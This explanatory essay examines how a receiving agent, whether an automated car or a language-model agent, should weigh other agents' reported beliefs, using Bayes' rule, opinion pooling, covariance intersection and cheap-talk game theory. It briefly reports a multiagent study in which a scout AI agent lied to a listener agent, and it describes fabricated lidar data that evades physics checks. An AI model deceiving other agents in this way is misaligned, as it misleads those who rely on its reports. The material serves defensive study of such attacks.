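# Trusting another agent's reported beliefs during real-time joint action

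## What is at stake when one agent acts on another's report?

In joint action, the result for each agent depends on what the others do at about the same time. Examples include cars merging onto a motorway, robots carrying a load together and software agents building one program. No agent sees everything that matters, so they tell one another what they have sensed and concluded and what they intend to do. Each then has to decide, often within a fraction of a second, how far to rely on these reports.

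Lidar, the laser scanner that many automated vehicles carry, cannot see through objects and gives a coarse picture of distant ones, as Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) explain in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*. In collaborative perception, several vehicles fill each other's gaps by combining their sensor data into one picture of the scene. The standards body SAE International notes in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) that automated driving need not depend on such cooperation to be safe. A car can always fall back on its own sensors, but sometimes a lorry blocks their view.

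### The sender, the receiver and the hidden state

The receiver cannot observe some fact about the world, called the hidden state. A sender that has observed it, or claims to have, reports on it. The receiver must then act before a deadline, and how well the action turns out depends on the hidden state, regardless of what the sender reported.

Suppose a car is approaching a spot hidden behind a lorry, and another car that can see the spot reports a stopped vehicle there. If the first car drives on despite a true report, it crashes. If it brakes hard for a false one, it stops for nothing, and the sender may gain, perhaps by getting through the junction first.

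Language-model agents can be in the same position. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. It had only the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate, and it was not warned that any scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. The car at the lorry has a harder problem because it has only one sender and so no overlapping reports to compare.

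### What the receiver can inspect

Reports differ in how much evidence they include, and raw data includes the most. In early fusion, vehicles exchange raw sensor readings, such as the cloud of points that a lidar records. The receiver can run its own object detector on the points. It can also test whether they are consistent with the physics of the scanner: the density should be believable, the laser angles should fit the device, and solid objects should block the view of whatever is behind them. These tests limit what a liar can send, but false data can still pass them. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues produced false point clouds that met all these conditions by simulating where the laser beams would have landed on an object that was not there.

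Raw data takes a lot of bandwidth, so many systems send feature maps instead, an approach called intermediate fusion. Feature maps are grids of numbers that a neural network computes from sensor readings and then uses to detect objects. A receiver with a compatible network can merge these maps with its own and measure how much they differ, but it can't directly check whether they are consistent with the physics of a laser, as it could with raw data.

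In late fusion, a vehicle sends a processed conclusion, a finished list of objects, which is smaller still. *Collective Perception Service* (2023), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, sets out a format for this message, which describes the objects' positions and movement as well as the sender's sensors and the areas they cover. The receiver can therefore check whether the sender was placed to see what it reports, and whether an object has jumped impossibly far between two messages. However, the message leaves out the readings behind the list, and a false entry takes no skill to write. The obvious remedy is to compare the list with the receiver's own view, but in the lorry example the receiver lacks that view.

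A sender that reports a bare conclusion has also decided how certain it must be before it reports "vehicle", and that threshold may suit only the sender's needs. Reporting a probability leaves the decision to the receiver. The ETSI format lets the sender accompany an object's type with a confidence level, generally a probability, that the type is right. But a single probability gives the receiver almost nothing to check. If a sender gives 70% and the spot turns out to be empty, it may still have judged well. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, a paper on weather forecasts, records the common complaint that "probability forecasts are never wrong". The receiver can test such a sender only over many reports, by checking whether the things it rated at 70% happened about 70% of the time. A sender that passes this test is well calibrated.

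All of these concern the present. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, sums them up as "Here I am, and here is what I see." A stated intention concerns the future, and FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2025) phrases it as "This is what I plan to do." The receiver has no fact to check yet and can only watch whether the sender's movements begin to fit the plan. The sender largely controls whether the report comes true, but even a sincere plan to change lanes becomes false if a cyclist appears a second later. Under the glossary's definition, receivers may therefore ignore a shared intention, and every road user is expected to drive competently whatever the others do.

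Software agents send the same four kinds of message: a test log, the sentence "the tests pass", a stated 80% confidence, and a promise to take on the login page. An agent that receives only the sentence cannot rerun the tests, because it needs the code to do so.

### Noise, honest error and lies

Some false reports are just noise. A car's satellite positioning receiver gives readings scattered around the true position, and the car passes them on. Averaging several readings shrinks this kind of error, but it doesn't correct a lasting fault. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a broken heat sensor that reports minus 50 degrees. It classes both kinds of sender as faulty nodes, participants that send wrong data without meaning any harm. The difference matters to whoever receives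 the reports, because a second reading from the same sender helps with noise but may only repeat the error when the fault is lasting.

An agent can honestly report probabilities that are too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of resolving, and to give a probability for each. Of the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the model resolved nine, or 10.3%, though its average forecast was 0.617. A forecast of 0.5 for every problem would have scored better on squared error, the usual measure. The forecasts still gave some information about which problems the model would resolve. It resolved four of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher, and five of the other 70. When a resolved problem was paired with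 an unresolved one, the resolved problem had the higher forecast about 71% of the time.

The model chose the problems itself and dropped any it rated below one half, which probably widened the gap, and proving theorems is very different from spotting vehicles. Still, an honest report of 62% can correspond to a true chance closer to 10%. Richardson notes that users can generally correct unreliable probabilities by relabelling them, reading "62%" as how often the event has happened when the forecaster gave that figure. This works only if the receiver has the sender's record, and two cars at a junction may never have met before.

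Agents that misreport deliberately differ further in whether they do it for their own benefit. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) draws this distinction for computers that store backups of one another's files. A rational participant departs from the rules if and only if doing so raises its net benefit, after accounting for drawbacks such as bandwidth use and the threat of penalties. A Byzantine participant may depart from them in any way and for any reason, including because it is broken or values the harm it does. Van der Heijden and colleagues report a similar split among attackers on the road. A driver who falsely reports that a road is blocked so that he can have it to himself benefits directly. Someone who injects a false braking message into a platoon, a line of cars driving very close together, may only want to cause a pile-up.

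Self-interested senders and saboteurs call for different defences. A receiver that knows what a self-interested sender wants can work out when it would lie, and can sometimes remove the incentive with a payment or a penalty. A saboteur may accept any penalty, so the receiver has to limit the damage it could do. The backup system of Aiyer and colleagues tolerates any number of rational, or self-interested, participants, but only if fewer than a third of all participants are Byzantine, a category that includes saboteurs. The classification also depends on what the receiver knows. Under their definition, a sender with an ordinary motive that nobody has guessed counts as Byzantine, since its behaviour is just as hard to predict.

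A valid signature shows who sent a message but not whether its contents are true, because an insider can falsify the data before signing it. The receiver's own sensor data can also be wrong. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *All Vehicles Can Lie* that an attacker can inject false returns into a car's lidar from outside, so that the car checks honest reports against corrupted data.

### The deadline and the shared plan

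A car has much less time to check another car's report than a scientist has to repeat a colleague's experiment. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives the usual rate of collaborative perception as 10 to 20 rounds a second, which leaves 50 to 100 milliseconds for each. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds and about 7 metres in half a second. The car keeps moving while it checks, so every check uses up some of the distance in which it could have braked. More senders can mean more delay as well as more evidence. In the earlier defences that Yu and colleagues reviewed, the number of checks in each round grew in proportion to the number of vehicles.

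Joint action also makes it risky to disbelieve a report, because a shared plan can fail when one agent doubts another. An agent acting alone can treat disbelief as the cautious choice, since it loses only what it might have learned from the report. In a coordinated merge, however, one car announces that it will open a gap for another to move into. If the second car doubts the announcement and brakes at the end of the slip road, it misses the gap and the cars behind it have to brake too.

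*The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, describes generals camped around a city who report what they observe to one another and must settle on a plan, while traitors among them "may do anything they wish". The loyal generals must all follow the same reasonable plan, so one who rightly distrusts a message and retreats while the rest attack has not solved the problem. If traitors can alter the messages they pass on, no method works unless more than two thirds of the generals are loyal, so a group of three cannot cope with one traitor among them.

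Anthropic found a similar problem among language-model agents. Groups of four had to choose between two options. The facts they all shared pointed to the wrong one, and the decisive facts were each known to only one member. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, but for most models, groups did so in only 17 to 36% of cases. Distrust may not explain the whole gap, since an informed agent may also fail to speak up or press its point, but a group that discounts its only informed member can be right only by luck.

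### What a wrong decision costs

For illustration, suppose a stopped vehicle is behind the lorry on one approach in a thousand. The car's prior, its probability estimate before any report arrives, is then 0.001. Its posterior is the estimate after it takes the report into account. How far the posterior should differ from the prior depends on how much more probable the report is when a vehicle is there than when the spot is empty. A needless hard stop has a harm of 1, in a unit that combines delay, discomfort and the risk from cars behind, and a collision has a harm of 50.

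The expected loss of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. If the probability of a vehicle is p, driving on has an expected loss of 50p, while stopping has a loss of 1. At the prior probability of 0.1%, driving on has an expected loss of 0.05, a twentieth of the loss from stopping, so the car should drive on. At 10%, driving on has an expected loss of 5, so the car should stop. The two losses are equal when 50p = 1, or p = 0.02, so the car should stop whenever its posterior probability of a vehicle exceeds 2%.

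This is the cost-loss rule that Richardson sets out for weather forecasts, under which a decision-maker takes protective action when the probability of the bad event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. Here the cost of 1 applies to every stop, needed or not. If it applied only to unneeded stops, the threshold would be 1/51, barely below 2%. The rule also assumes that costs can be put into numbers and that the decision-maker cares only about the long-run average. A manufacturer more averse to crashes than that average implies would count a collision as worse than 50 and set its threshold below 2%.

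With the same figures, a car that ignores every report can expect one collision in a thousand approaches, for a loss of 50. A car with a perfectly reliable sender stops once, for a loss of 1. A car that obeys every report and meets a liar each time stops a thousand times, for a loss of 1,000. Compared with ignoring all reports, obeying them can therefore reduce the loss by at most 49 but increase it by as much as 950. Between these extremes, obeying is better as long as there are fewer than 49 false alarms for each real vehicle.

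A threshold of 2% also makes the car easy to stop. A sender that wants the junction to itself only has to raise the car's probability that another vehicle is there from 0.1% to just over 2%. A false all-clear has much less effect in this example, because the car was going to drive on anyway. It would change what the car does only if something else, such as a glimpse from the car's own sensors, had already raised the probability past the threshold.

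## How far should a report move the receiver's own estimate?

The car approaching the lorry starts with a 0.1% probability that a stopped vehicle is behind the lorry, and it should stop if a report raises that probability above 2%. A report of "vehicle" is strong evidence if nearly all such reports come from cars that have seen one, but weak evidence if many come from cars that would have sent it whether or not they had seen one, even when this particular sender is honest.

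### Bayes' rule in odds form

The calculation is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.1% is the same as odds of 1 to 999. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the receiver's estimate, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

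Suppose first that every sender is honest and has a detector that finds 95% of stopped vehicles and raises a false alarm at 1% of empty spots. The likelihood ratio of the report "vehicle" is 0.95/0.01 = 95. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by this ratio gives posterior odds of 95 to 999, a probability of 8.7%, so the car should stop.

The probability is only 8.7%, even with such a good detector, because there is rarely a vehicle behind the lorry. In 100,000 approaches, a vehicle is there only 100 times, and the sender reports it 95 times. The other 99,900 approaches produce 999 false alarms. More than nine in ten reports of "vehicle" are therefore false, and stopping is right only because a collision is so much worse than a needless stop.

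In a medical example from Neyman (2024), *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a test is ten times as likely to come up positive for people who have it as for people who don't. A positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%. Neyman also measures the strength of evidence in log odds, because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms.

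### When some senders would lie

A message about a detection is distinct from the detection itself. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, makes this distinction for testimony in court. A witness may report evidence that exists or, by mistake or fabrication, evidence that does not. The probability of the testimony has to include both possibilities.

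Suppose that 10% of senders always report "vehicle", whatever they see, and that the receiver can't tell them from the honest 90%. When a vehicle is there, the report arrives with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.955. When the spot is empty, it arrives with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.109. The likelihood ratio falls from 95 to 0.955/0.109 = 8.8 and the posterior from 8.7% to 0.87%, so the car should now drive on. The liars hardly change how often a real vehicle is reported, but they make false alarms about eleven times as common. In this example, the car should drive on despite the report once liars exceed about 3.7% of senders.

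A better detector would not solve the problem. *A defense of Columbo* defines a "lie factor" as the probability that a witness reports evidence that does not exist, divided by the probability that the witness correctly reports evidence that does. The likelihood ratio of the testimony can never exceed the inverse of this factor. Here the lie factor is 0.1, so even if honest senders never made a mistake, the ratio would be only 1/0.1 = 10, which raises the car's probability to 1%.

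The report "clear" keeps its full weight, because these liars never send it. Its probability is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 if a vehicle is there and 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 if not, and the ratio of about 0.05 is exactly what it would be if every sender were honest. If a glimpse from the car's own sensors had raised its probability to 5%, "clear" would bring it down to 0.27%, and the car could drive on. A saboteur who wanted a crash would lie in the other direction, and then "clear" would be the weakened report:

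| Senders | Ratio of "vehicle" | Probability after "vehicle" | Ratio of "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 95 | 8.7% | 0.05 |
| 10% always report "vehicle" | 8.8 | 0.87% | 0.05 |
| 10% always report "clear" | 95 | 8.7% | 0.15 |

These figures assume that liars have fixed habits. A sender that knows how the receiver discounts its messages may change what it sends, and game theory covers that case.

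The report is also evidence about the sender. A report of "vehicle" raises the probability that the sender is a habitual liar from 10% to 91%, since most such reports come from liars. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) gives a simpler example of updating both estimates, in which a person who hears that the Earth is flat should find the claim slightly more likely than before and the speaker less reliable. With this method, an honest sender that reports something rare looks just like a liar until the receiver checks the outcome. If the receiver passes the lorry and finds a vehicle there, the probability that the sender was a habitual liar returns to about 10%.

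Asking the same sender again helps very little. Suppose the sender scans the spot a second time, with errors independent of the first scan's, and reports "vehicle" again. Two such reports from an honest sender would be almost conclusive, but a habitual liar would always send both, so together they have a likelihood ratio of only 9.1, compared with 8.8 for one. The same report from a second sender, whose honesty and errors are independent of the first's, adds much more evidence. The two senders' ratios multiply to 77, which gives a posterior of 7.1%, so the car should stop.

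### Combining measurements

Many reports are measurements, such as a distance or a speed. The usual measure of how uncertain they are is the variance, the average squared error, and its inverse is the precision. If two estimates x₁ and x₂ have variances v₁ and v₂ and their errors are unrelated, the receiver should weight each estimate by its precision:

x = (x₁/v₁ + x₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂), with variance v = 1 / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

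This weighting has the smallest mean squared error under those conditions, as Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024) explain in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, a tutorial on combining estimates in networks of vehicles and other agents.

Suppose the receiver measures the distance to the lorry as 40 metres with a variance of 1, and another car's report implies 45 metres with a variance of 4. The receiver's own reading has a weight of 0.8 and the report a weight of 0.2, so the combined estimate is 41 metres with a variance of 0.8. This variance is lower than that of the receiver's reading alone, so it can be worth using a report from a car with worse sensors.

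The stated variance is also a report, however. If the sender gives its variance as 0.01 instead of 4, its weight rises from 20% to 99% and the combined estimate moves to almost 45 metres. A sender can easily understate its variance, whether through overconfidence or dishonesty.

The formula also ignores how far the two estimates disagree. If the report implied 80 metres, the combined estimate would be 48 metres, still with a variance of 0.8. But with the stated variances, the two readings should typically differ by about 2.2 metres, so a gap of 40 metres is too large to be ordinary noise. The sender is probably faulty, lying or describing a different lorry, and 48 metres is a poor estimate in all three cases. If the receiver gives some probability to such senders from the start, it will discount the report more as the gap grows, much as it discounted the habitual liars.

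### Why a sender's 80% is not the receiver's 80%

A reported probability combines the sender's prior with its evidence. Suppose a sender reports an 80% chance of a stopped vehicle, which is odds of 4 to 1. If its developers built the detector on examples of which half contained a stopped vehicle, it may have started from even odds, in which case its evidence has a likelihood ratio of only 4. A receiver that starts from 0.1% should then raise its estimate to only 0.4% and drive on. But if the sender also started from 0.1%, it must have had evidence with a ratio of about 4,000 to reach 80%, and a receiver with no evidence of its own should adopt the 80% and stop.

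The sender can avoid this confusion by passing on the likelihood ratio. *Adams Conditioning and Likelihood Ratio Transfer Mediated Inference* (2016) works through such exchanges, including one about a witness to the colour of a taxi. If one agent reports that the evidence has a probability of 90% if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false, the ratio is 9, and the second agent multiplies its own prior odds by 9. The ratio still depends on the sender's honesty and judgement, but not on the sender's prior.

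A receiver that has the sender's past record can use it to adjust the sender's probabilities, for example by treating a reported 80% chance of a stopped vehicle as 30%. This adjustment is suitable only in places like those in the record. If stopped vehicles were common in those places but are rare in the current one, 30% is too high.

A record that separates cases with a vehicle from empty cases works better. Suppose the sender reported 80% in 300 of 1,000 past cases with a vehicle and in 10 of 1,000 empty cases. Its "80%" then has a likelihood ratio of 30, whatever the sender meant by it. At the lorry, the receiver's posterior is 2.9%, so it should stop. Such a record corrects for the sender's prior, overconfidence and habitual lies, as long as the sender keeps behaving as it did.

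A sender can be well calibrated without being useful. A sender that reports a 0.1% chance of a vehicle at every lorry, without looking, is perfectly calibrated if a vehicle is there one time in a thousand. But its report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the receiver's estimate.

Treating an opinion as evidence goes back to Morris (1974), whose *Decision Analysis Expert Use* set out how a decision-maker could encode what it knows about an expert and apply Bayesian inference to the expert's opinion. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, describe the version for groups as perhaps "the rationally required one", but doubt that it is practical. The receiver would need a probability for every combination of opinions the senders might report, in every possible state of the world, and it is unclear where these probabilities would come from.

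*Combining Expert Judgments*, a sequel to Morris's paper, offered a shortcut for a continuous quantity and a single calibrated expert. The receiver multiplies the expert's probabilities by its own prior and rescales the result to add to 1. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects that this rule doesn't account for the receiver's beliefs about how much its own assessment and the expert's depend on each other. To calibrate the expert properly, the receiver has to work out that dependence, which the shortcut was meant to avoid.

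### Averaging probabilities or multiplying them

A receiver that lacks such a model can combine the probabilities with a fixed formula, which is called opinion pooling. Genest and Zidek (1986) reviewed the early literature in *Combining Probability Distributions*, and the main formulas are still in use. Linear pooling averages the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, averages the log-odds for a yes-or-no claim. Multiplicative pooling, in its simplest form, multiplies the odds.

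Different pooling rules can give very different results. *Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025) gives the example of a reader who assigns a claim a probability of 0.4 and then reads a columnist who assigns it 0.8. Linear pooling gives 0.6, while multiplicative pooling gives about 0.73 because the reader's mild doubt only partly offsets the columnist's stronger confidence.

For the car at the lorry, the choice of formula determines whether the car stops. Its own probability is 0.1% and the sender reports 80%. With equal weights, linear pooling gives 40% and logarithmic pooling gives 6%, and the car stops in either case. Simple multiplicative pooling gives 0.4%, and the car drives on. None of these formulas gives 80%, which would be the right answer if the sender had started from the same 0.1% and the receiver had no evidence to add. The formulas don't take into account how the sender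 arrived at 80%, so the receiver has to choose one that fits what it knows about the sender.

Linear pooling is simple and often does well in practice, but it can waste information. Neyman imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, another looks under the second, and neither finds anything. Each gives the bed they checked a probability of 0.04% and splits the rest equally between the other two. Together they have almost proved that the monster is under the third bed, yet linear pooling gives that bed only 49.98%. Logarithmic pooling gives it 94.6%, because a very low probability from either expert greatly lowers a bed's pooled probability.

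With linear pooling, the result also depends on whether the receiver pools before or after updating on new evidence, which is awkward when messages arrive at irregular times. Suppose the car and the sender have estimates of 0.1% and 80%, and both learn of new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. If each updates and the receiver then averages, the result is 49%. If the receiver averages first and then updates, it is 87%. Logarithmic pooling gives 39% either way. Dietrich and List point out that when the order matters, someone can manipulate the group's opinion by choosing when to disclose a fact.

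They accept linear pooling as a fair compromise between people but not as a way to track the evidence, which may be a little too harsh. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, showed that a linear pool follows from Bayes' theorem when the receiver has specified only the average of what it expects the experts to report and wants its formula to meet a consistency condition. Linear pooling may therefore suit a receiver that knows very little about its senders.

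Both kinds of averaging are vulnerable to a sender that exaggerates. With equal weights, a report of 100% makes the linear average at least 50%, however certain the receiver was that the spot was empty. A report of 99.9999% would move the car's logarithmic average from 0.1% to 97%. A dishonest sender can report these numbers as easily as any others. The receiver can instead consider who would send such a number. If it concludes that a tenth of senders would do so regardless of what they saw, it gives the report a likelihood ratio of at most 10.

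### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose two cars each report a vehicle behind the lorry, and each report alone has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the cars looked separately and their errors are unrelated, the ratios multiply to 100, and the receiver's probability that a vehicle is there rises from 0.1% to 9.1%. But if both cars are relaying a detection from one roadside camera, the combined ratio is still 10 and the probability rises only to 1%. A receiving car that counts the camera's detection twice therefore stops when it should drive on.

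The general rule is that the receiver multiplies its current odds by the likelihood ratio of the second report given the first. For an exact copy this ratio is 1, because the copy would have arrived whether or not the vehicle was there. Many reports fall between exact copies and independent evidence. In Neyman's medical example, a false positive on one test may make a false positive on another more likely, and a patient who treats five such tests as independent will become too confident.

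The averaging formulas make sense when the evidence is shared. Neyman shows this with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see one earlier toss land heads and report a probability of 2/3 that tomorrow's toss will land heads. If they saw the same toss, the correct combined probability is still 2/3, and both kinds of averaging give this answer. If they saw different tosses, the correct probability is 3/4, so averaging gives an estimate that is too low.

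Multiplying the odds would give 4/5 here, which is too high. The two tosses were physically separate, but each is evidence about tomorrow's toss only through what it shows about the coin, so they partly overlap as predictors. Two cars with the same model of detector may have a similar problem, because they can make the same mistake even when they look at the spot from different places.

According to Dietrich and List, geometric pooling suits agents who have the same information but interpret it differently, while multiplicative pooling suits agents whose information is entirely private, apart from a common background. If private evidence has moved each of several climate experts from a low prior to 0.9, the group's probability should be higher than 0.9. The common prior must appear in the product only once, so the receiver has to divide out the extra copies.

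Most groups fall between these cases. One compromise is to add up the experts' shifts in log-odds from the prior, giving each shift a weight below 1. Neyman reports that Satopää and colleagues got good results on real forecasts with a weight of 2 divided by the number of forecasters. Ten forecasters then count for as much as two independent ones. That weight came from forecasting data, and there is no reason to expect it to fit a convoy of cars.

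The same error affects measurements. Two estimates, each with a variance of 4, combine to a variance of 2 if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of one half, the correct figure is 3, and if the estimates are copies of one reading, it is still 4. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a model for combining sources whose dependence the receiver can describe. In a network of vehicles, the receiver often can't describe it. Cars process what they have received before they pass it on, so a car may even get its own measurement back as apparent confirmation. In *Decentralized Data Fusion*, Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues call the repeated use of common information "data incest" and warn that keeping track of it can be impossible.

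### Combining estimates when the overlap is unknown

In the late 1990s Julier and Uhlmann proposed a method for this situation, covariance intersection. It uses the precision-weighting formula with one change, a number ω between 0 and 1 that divides the weight between the two estimates:

1/v = ω/v₁ + (1 − ω)/v₂

x = v × (ωx₁/v₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/v₂)

The ordinary formula adds the precisions of the two estimates. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them instead, so that evidence the estimates may share is not counted twice. The receiver normally chooses the weight ω that minimizes the combined uncertainty. As Forsling, Noack and Hendeby explain, the resulting variance is never smaller than the true one, whatever the correlation, as long as neither agent has understated its own uncertainty.

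For a single number, this caution leaves little reason to combine the two estimates. With the variances of 1 and 4 from the lorry example, the combined variance is smallest at ω = 1, which means keeping the receiver's own estimate and ignoring the report. The ordinary formula would have given a variance of 0.8, but the receiver cannot rely on that improvement if the sender's reading might be partly a copy of the receiver's.

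Covariance intersection does much better when the two estimates are precise in different directions. Suppose two cars at right angles to each other locate a pedestrian. Each car's estimate has a variance of 1 in one direction and 4 in the other, with the directions swapped for the second car. Either estimate alone has a total variance of 5. Covariance intersection reduces this to 3.2, even if the receiver knows nothing about how the errors are correlated. If the receiver knew that the errors were independent, the ordinary formula would give 1.6, half as much.

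Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method gives a tighter guaranteed bound than covariance intersection when combining two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, covariance intersection is not necessarily the best.

The guarantee does not hold if the sender lies about its uncertainty. If the sender falsely states a variance of 0.01, the formula for a single number adopts the sender's estimate and discards the receiver's own. This is worse than the ordinary formula, which would give the sender's estimate 99% of the weight. Covariance intersection protects the receiver from counting honest evidence twice, but the receiver has to judge separately whether to believe the stated uncertainty.

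### Agreement can leave the answer undiscovered

A theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) suggests that honest agents should be able to reach agreement by exchanging probabilities. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The proof also assumes that both revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that each can rely on the other to do so.

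These are strong assumptions for agents on a road. Cars from different manufacturers may start from different priors. A message that may have been lost does not create common knowledge. The theorem also concerns agents' actual beliefs, which may differ from what a dishonest agent reports.

Time is another obstacle. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) describes a procedure due to Aaronson in which two agents take turns sending "low", "medium" or "high", depending on how their expectation compares with what an outside observer would infer from the messages so far. The number of messages needed for approximate agreement does not depend on how much the agents know. But the general upper limit is 100,000 messages to reach estimates that typically differ by no more than 20 percentage points. At 20 messages a second, that would take over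 80 minutes, although particular cases may need far fewer messages.

Two agents can agree immediately and still not know the answer. In an example that Frongillo and colleagues discuss, each agent sees one random bit, a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and wants to know whether the two bits differ. Neither bit alone gives any information about this, so both agents report 50%. Repeating the exchange changes nothing, even though the two bits together determine the answer.

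Two software agents could easily be in this position. One has written the part of a program that sends dates, and the other has written the part that reads them. Each knows which of two date formats it used but thinks the other is equally likely to have used either. Asked for the probability that the parts will fail to work together, both honestly answer 50%. Linear, logarithmic and multiplicative pooling also return 50%. Perfect calibration would not help, because 50% is the right probability given what each agent knows.

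Frongillo and colleagues identify a condition that rules this out. Roughly, each agent's information must be worth less to someone who already has the other's, and this must remain true as their messages narrow down what each could have seen. If so, agents that nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach by sharing everything. Two cars that both look at the same spot may well meet the condition. The two programmers do not, because each one's format is useless without the other's. They would have to send the formats themselves, which would take one bit in each direction.

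## What can be learned from a sender with different aims?

The liars in the lorry example had fixed habits, so the receiver could calculate how far to discount their reports. A sender with aims of its own can anticipate the discount and exaggerate to make up for it, and the receiver can anticipate the exaggeration, and so on. Game theorists deal with this regress by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

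*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) applied this idea to what economists now call cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct effect on either agent's payoff, bind nobody and cannot be checked. In the standard version of the model, the sender observes a state x, a number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely, and sends a message. The receiver then chooses a number as its action. The receiver's loss is the squared distance between the action and x. The sender's loss is the squared distance between the action and x + b, where b is the sender's bias. Both agents know b, but only the sender knows x.

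Suppose a van is joining a motorway and reports how long a gap it needs, which could be anything from 0 to 100 metres. The car behind wants to open exactly the gap the van needs, because a longer one slows the traffic unnecessarily. The van would like 4 metres more than it needs. On a scale where 100 metres is 1, the van's bias is 0.04.

### Exact reports break down, but vague ones can survive

If the car believes whatever number it receives, a van that needs 30 metres will report 34. If the car expects this and subtracts 4, the van will report 38. Whatever the car subtracts, the van gains by adding 4 metres more than that, so its reports can't reveal the exact need in any equilibrium.

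Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the state. The van can therefore exaggerate only by naming the next interval up, and the car may then leave a much longer gap than even the van wants.

The lengths of the intervals follow from the senders at the boundaries. Suppose one interval runs from r to s and the next from s to t. A receiver that knows only the interval does best by choosing its midpoint. A sender whose state is exactly s wants the action s + b, and it must be indifferent between the two midpoints. If it preferred the upper one, senders just below the boundary would prefer it too and would report the wrong interval. The sender's ideal action must therefore be equally far from both midpoints:

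(s + b) − (r + s)/2 = (s + t)/2 − (s + b)

This simplifies to:

t − s = (s − r) + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one before it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the first has length L, the lengths add up to NL + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since L must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1.

With the van's bias of 0.04, this expression is 0.96 for four intervals and 1.6 for five, so there can be at most four. Their lengths are 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49, which puts the boundaries at 1, 18 and 51 metres. A van that needs 18 metres wants 22. Naming the second interval gets it 9.5 metres and naming the third gets it 34.5, both 12.5 metres from what it wants.

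If the van wanted 12 extra metres, a bias of 0.12, there could be only two intervals, with lengths of 0.26 and 0.74. From a bias of 0.25 upwards even two are impossible, and the reports convey nothing. The table gives the car's typical error, the square root of its average squared error, in the equilibrium with the most intervals:

| Van's bias | Ranges it can report (metres) | Car's typical error |
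|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | Seven ranges | 5.7 metres |
| 4 metres | 0–1, 1–18, 18–51, 51–100 | 11.5 metres |
| 12 metres | 0–26, 26–100 | 18.8 metres |
| 25 metres or more | None | 28.9 metres |

A small conflict of interest therefore causes disproportionate harm. With a bias of 1 metre, the car's typical error is almost 6 metres, because the car can't believe any precise number. The van is also worse off. With a bias of 4 metres, it typically misses its own ideal gap by about 12 metres, but it would miss by only 4 if it could commit to telling the truth. Reports of a small need are the most precise, because a van that wants a longer gap has little reason to understate its need.

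Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that these equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

There is also always an equilibrium in which the receiver learns nothing. If the car ignores every report, the van loses nothing by sending random ones, and if the reports are random, the car is right to ignore them. Economists call this babbling. It can happen even when the two agents want exactly the same thing, so shared aims alone don't guarantee that they will understand each other. Before the sender sees the state, both agents would prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, but nothing in the model ensures that they reach it. The table therefore shows the most the car can learn.

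### The receiver's own sensors can silence the sender

*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) shows that a sender may reveal less to a receiver that has evidence of its own. A car with some view of the van can therefore do no better than a car with none.

One of her examples has three equally likely states, which for the van could be needing a gap of 0, 50 or 100 metres. The van wants 33 metres more than it needs. In the best equilibrium without sensors, the van reveals whether it needs a gap, and the car opens 75 metres if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A van that needs no gap wants 33 metres, but it tells the truth because 0 is closer to 33 than 75 is.

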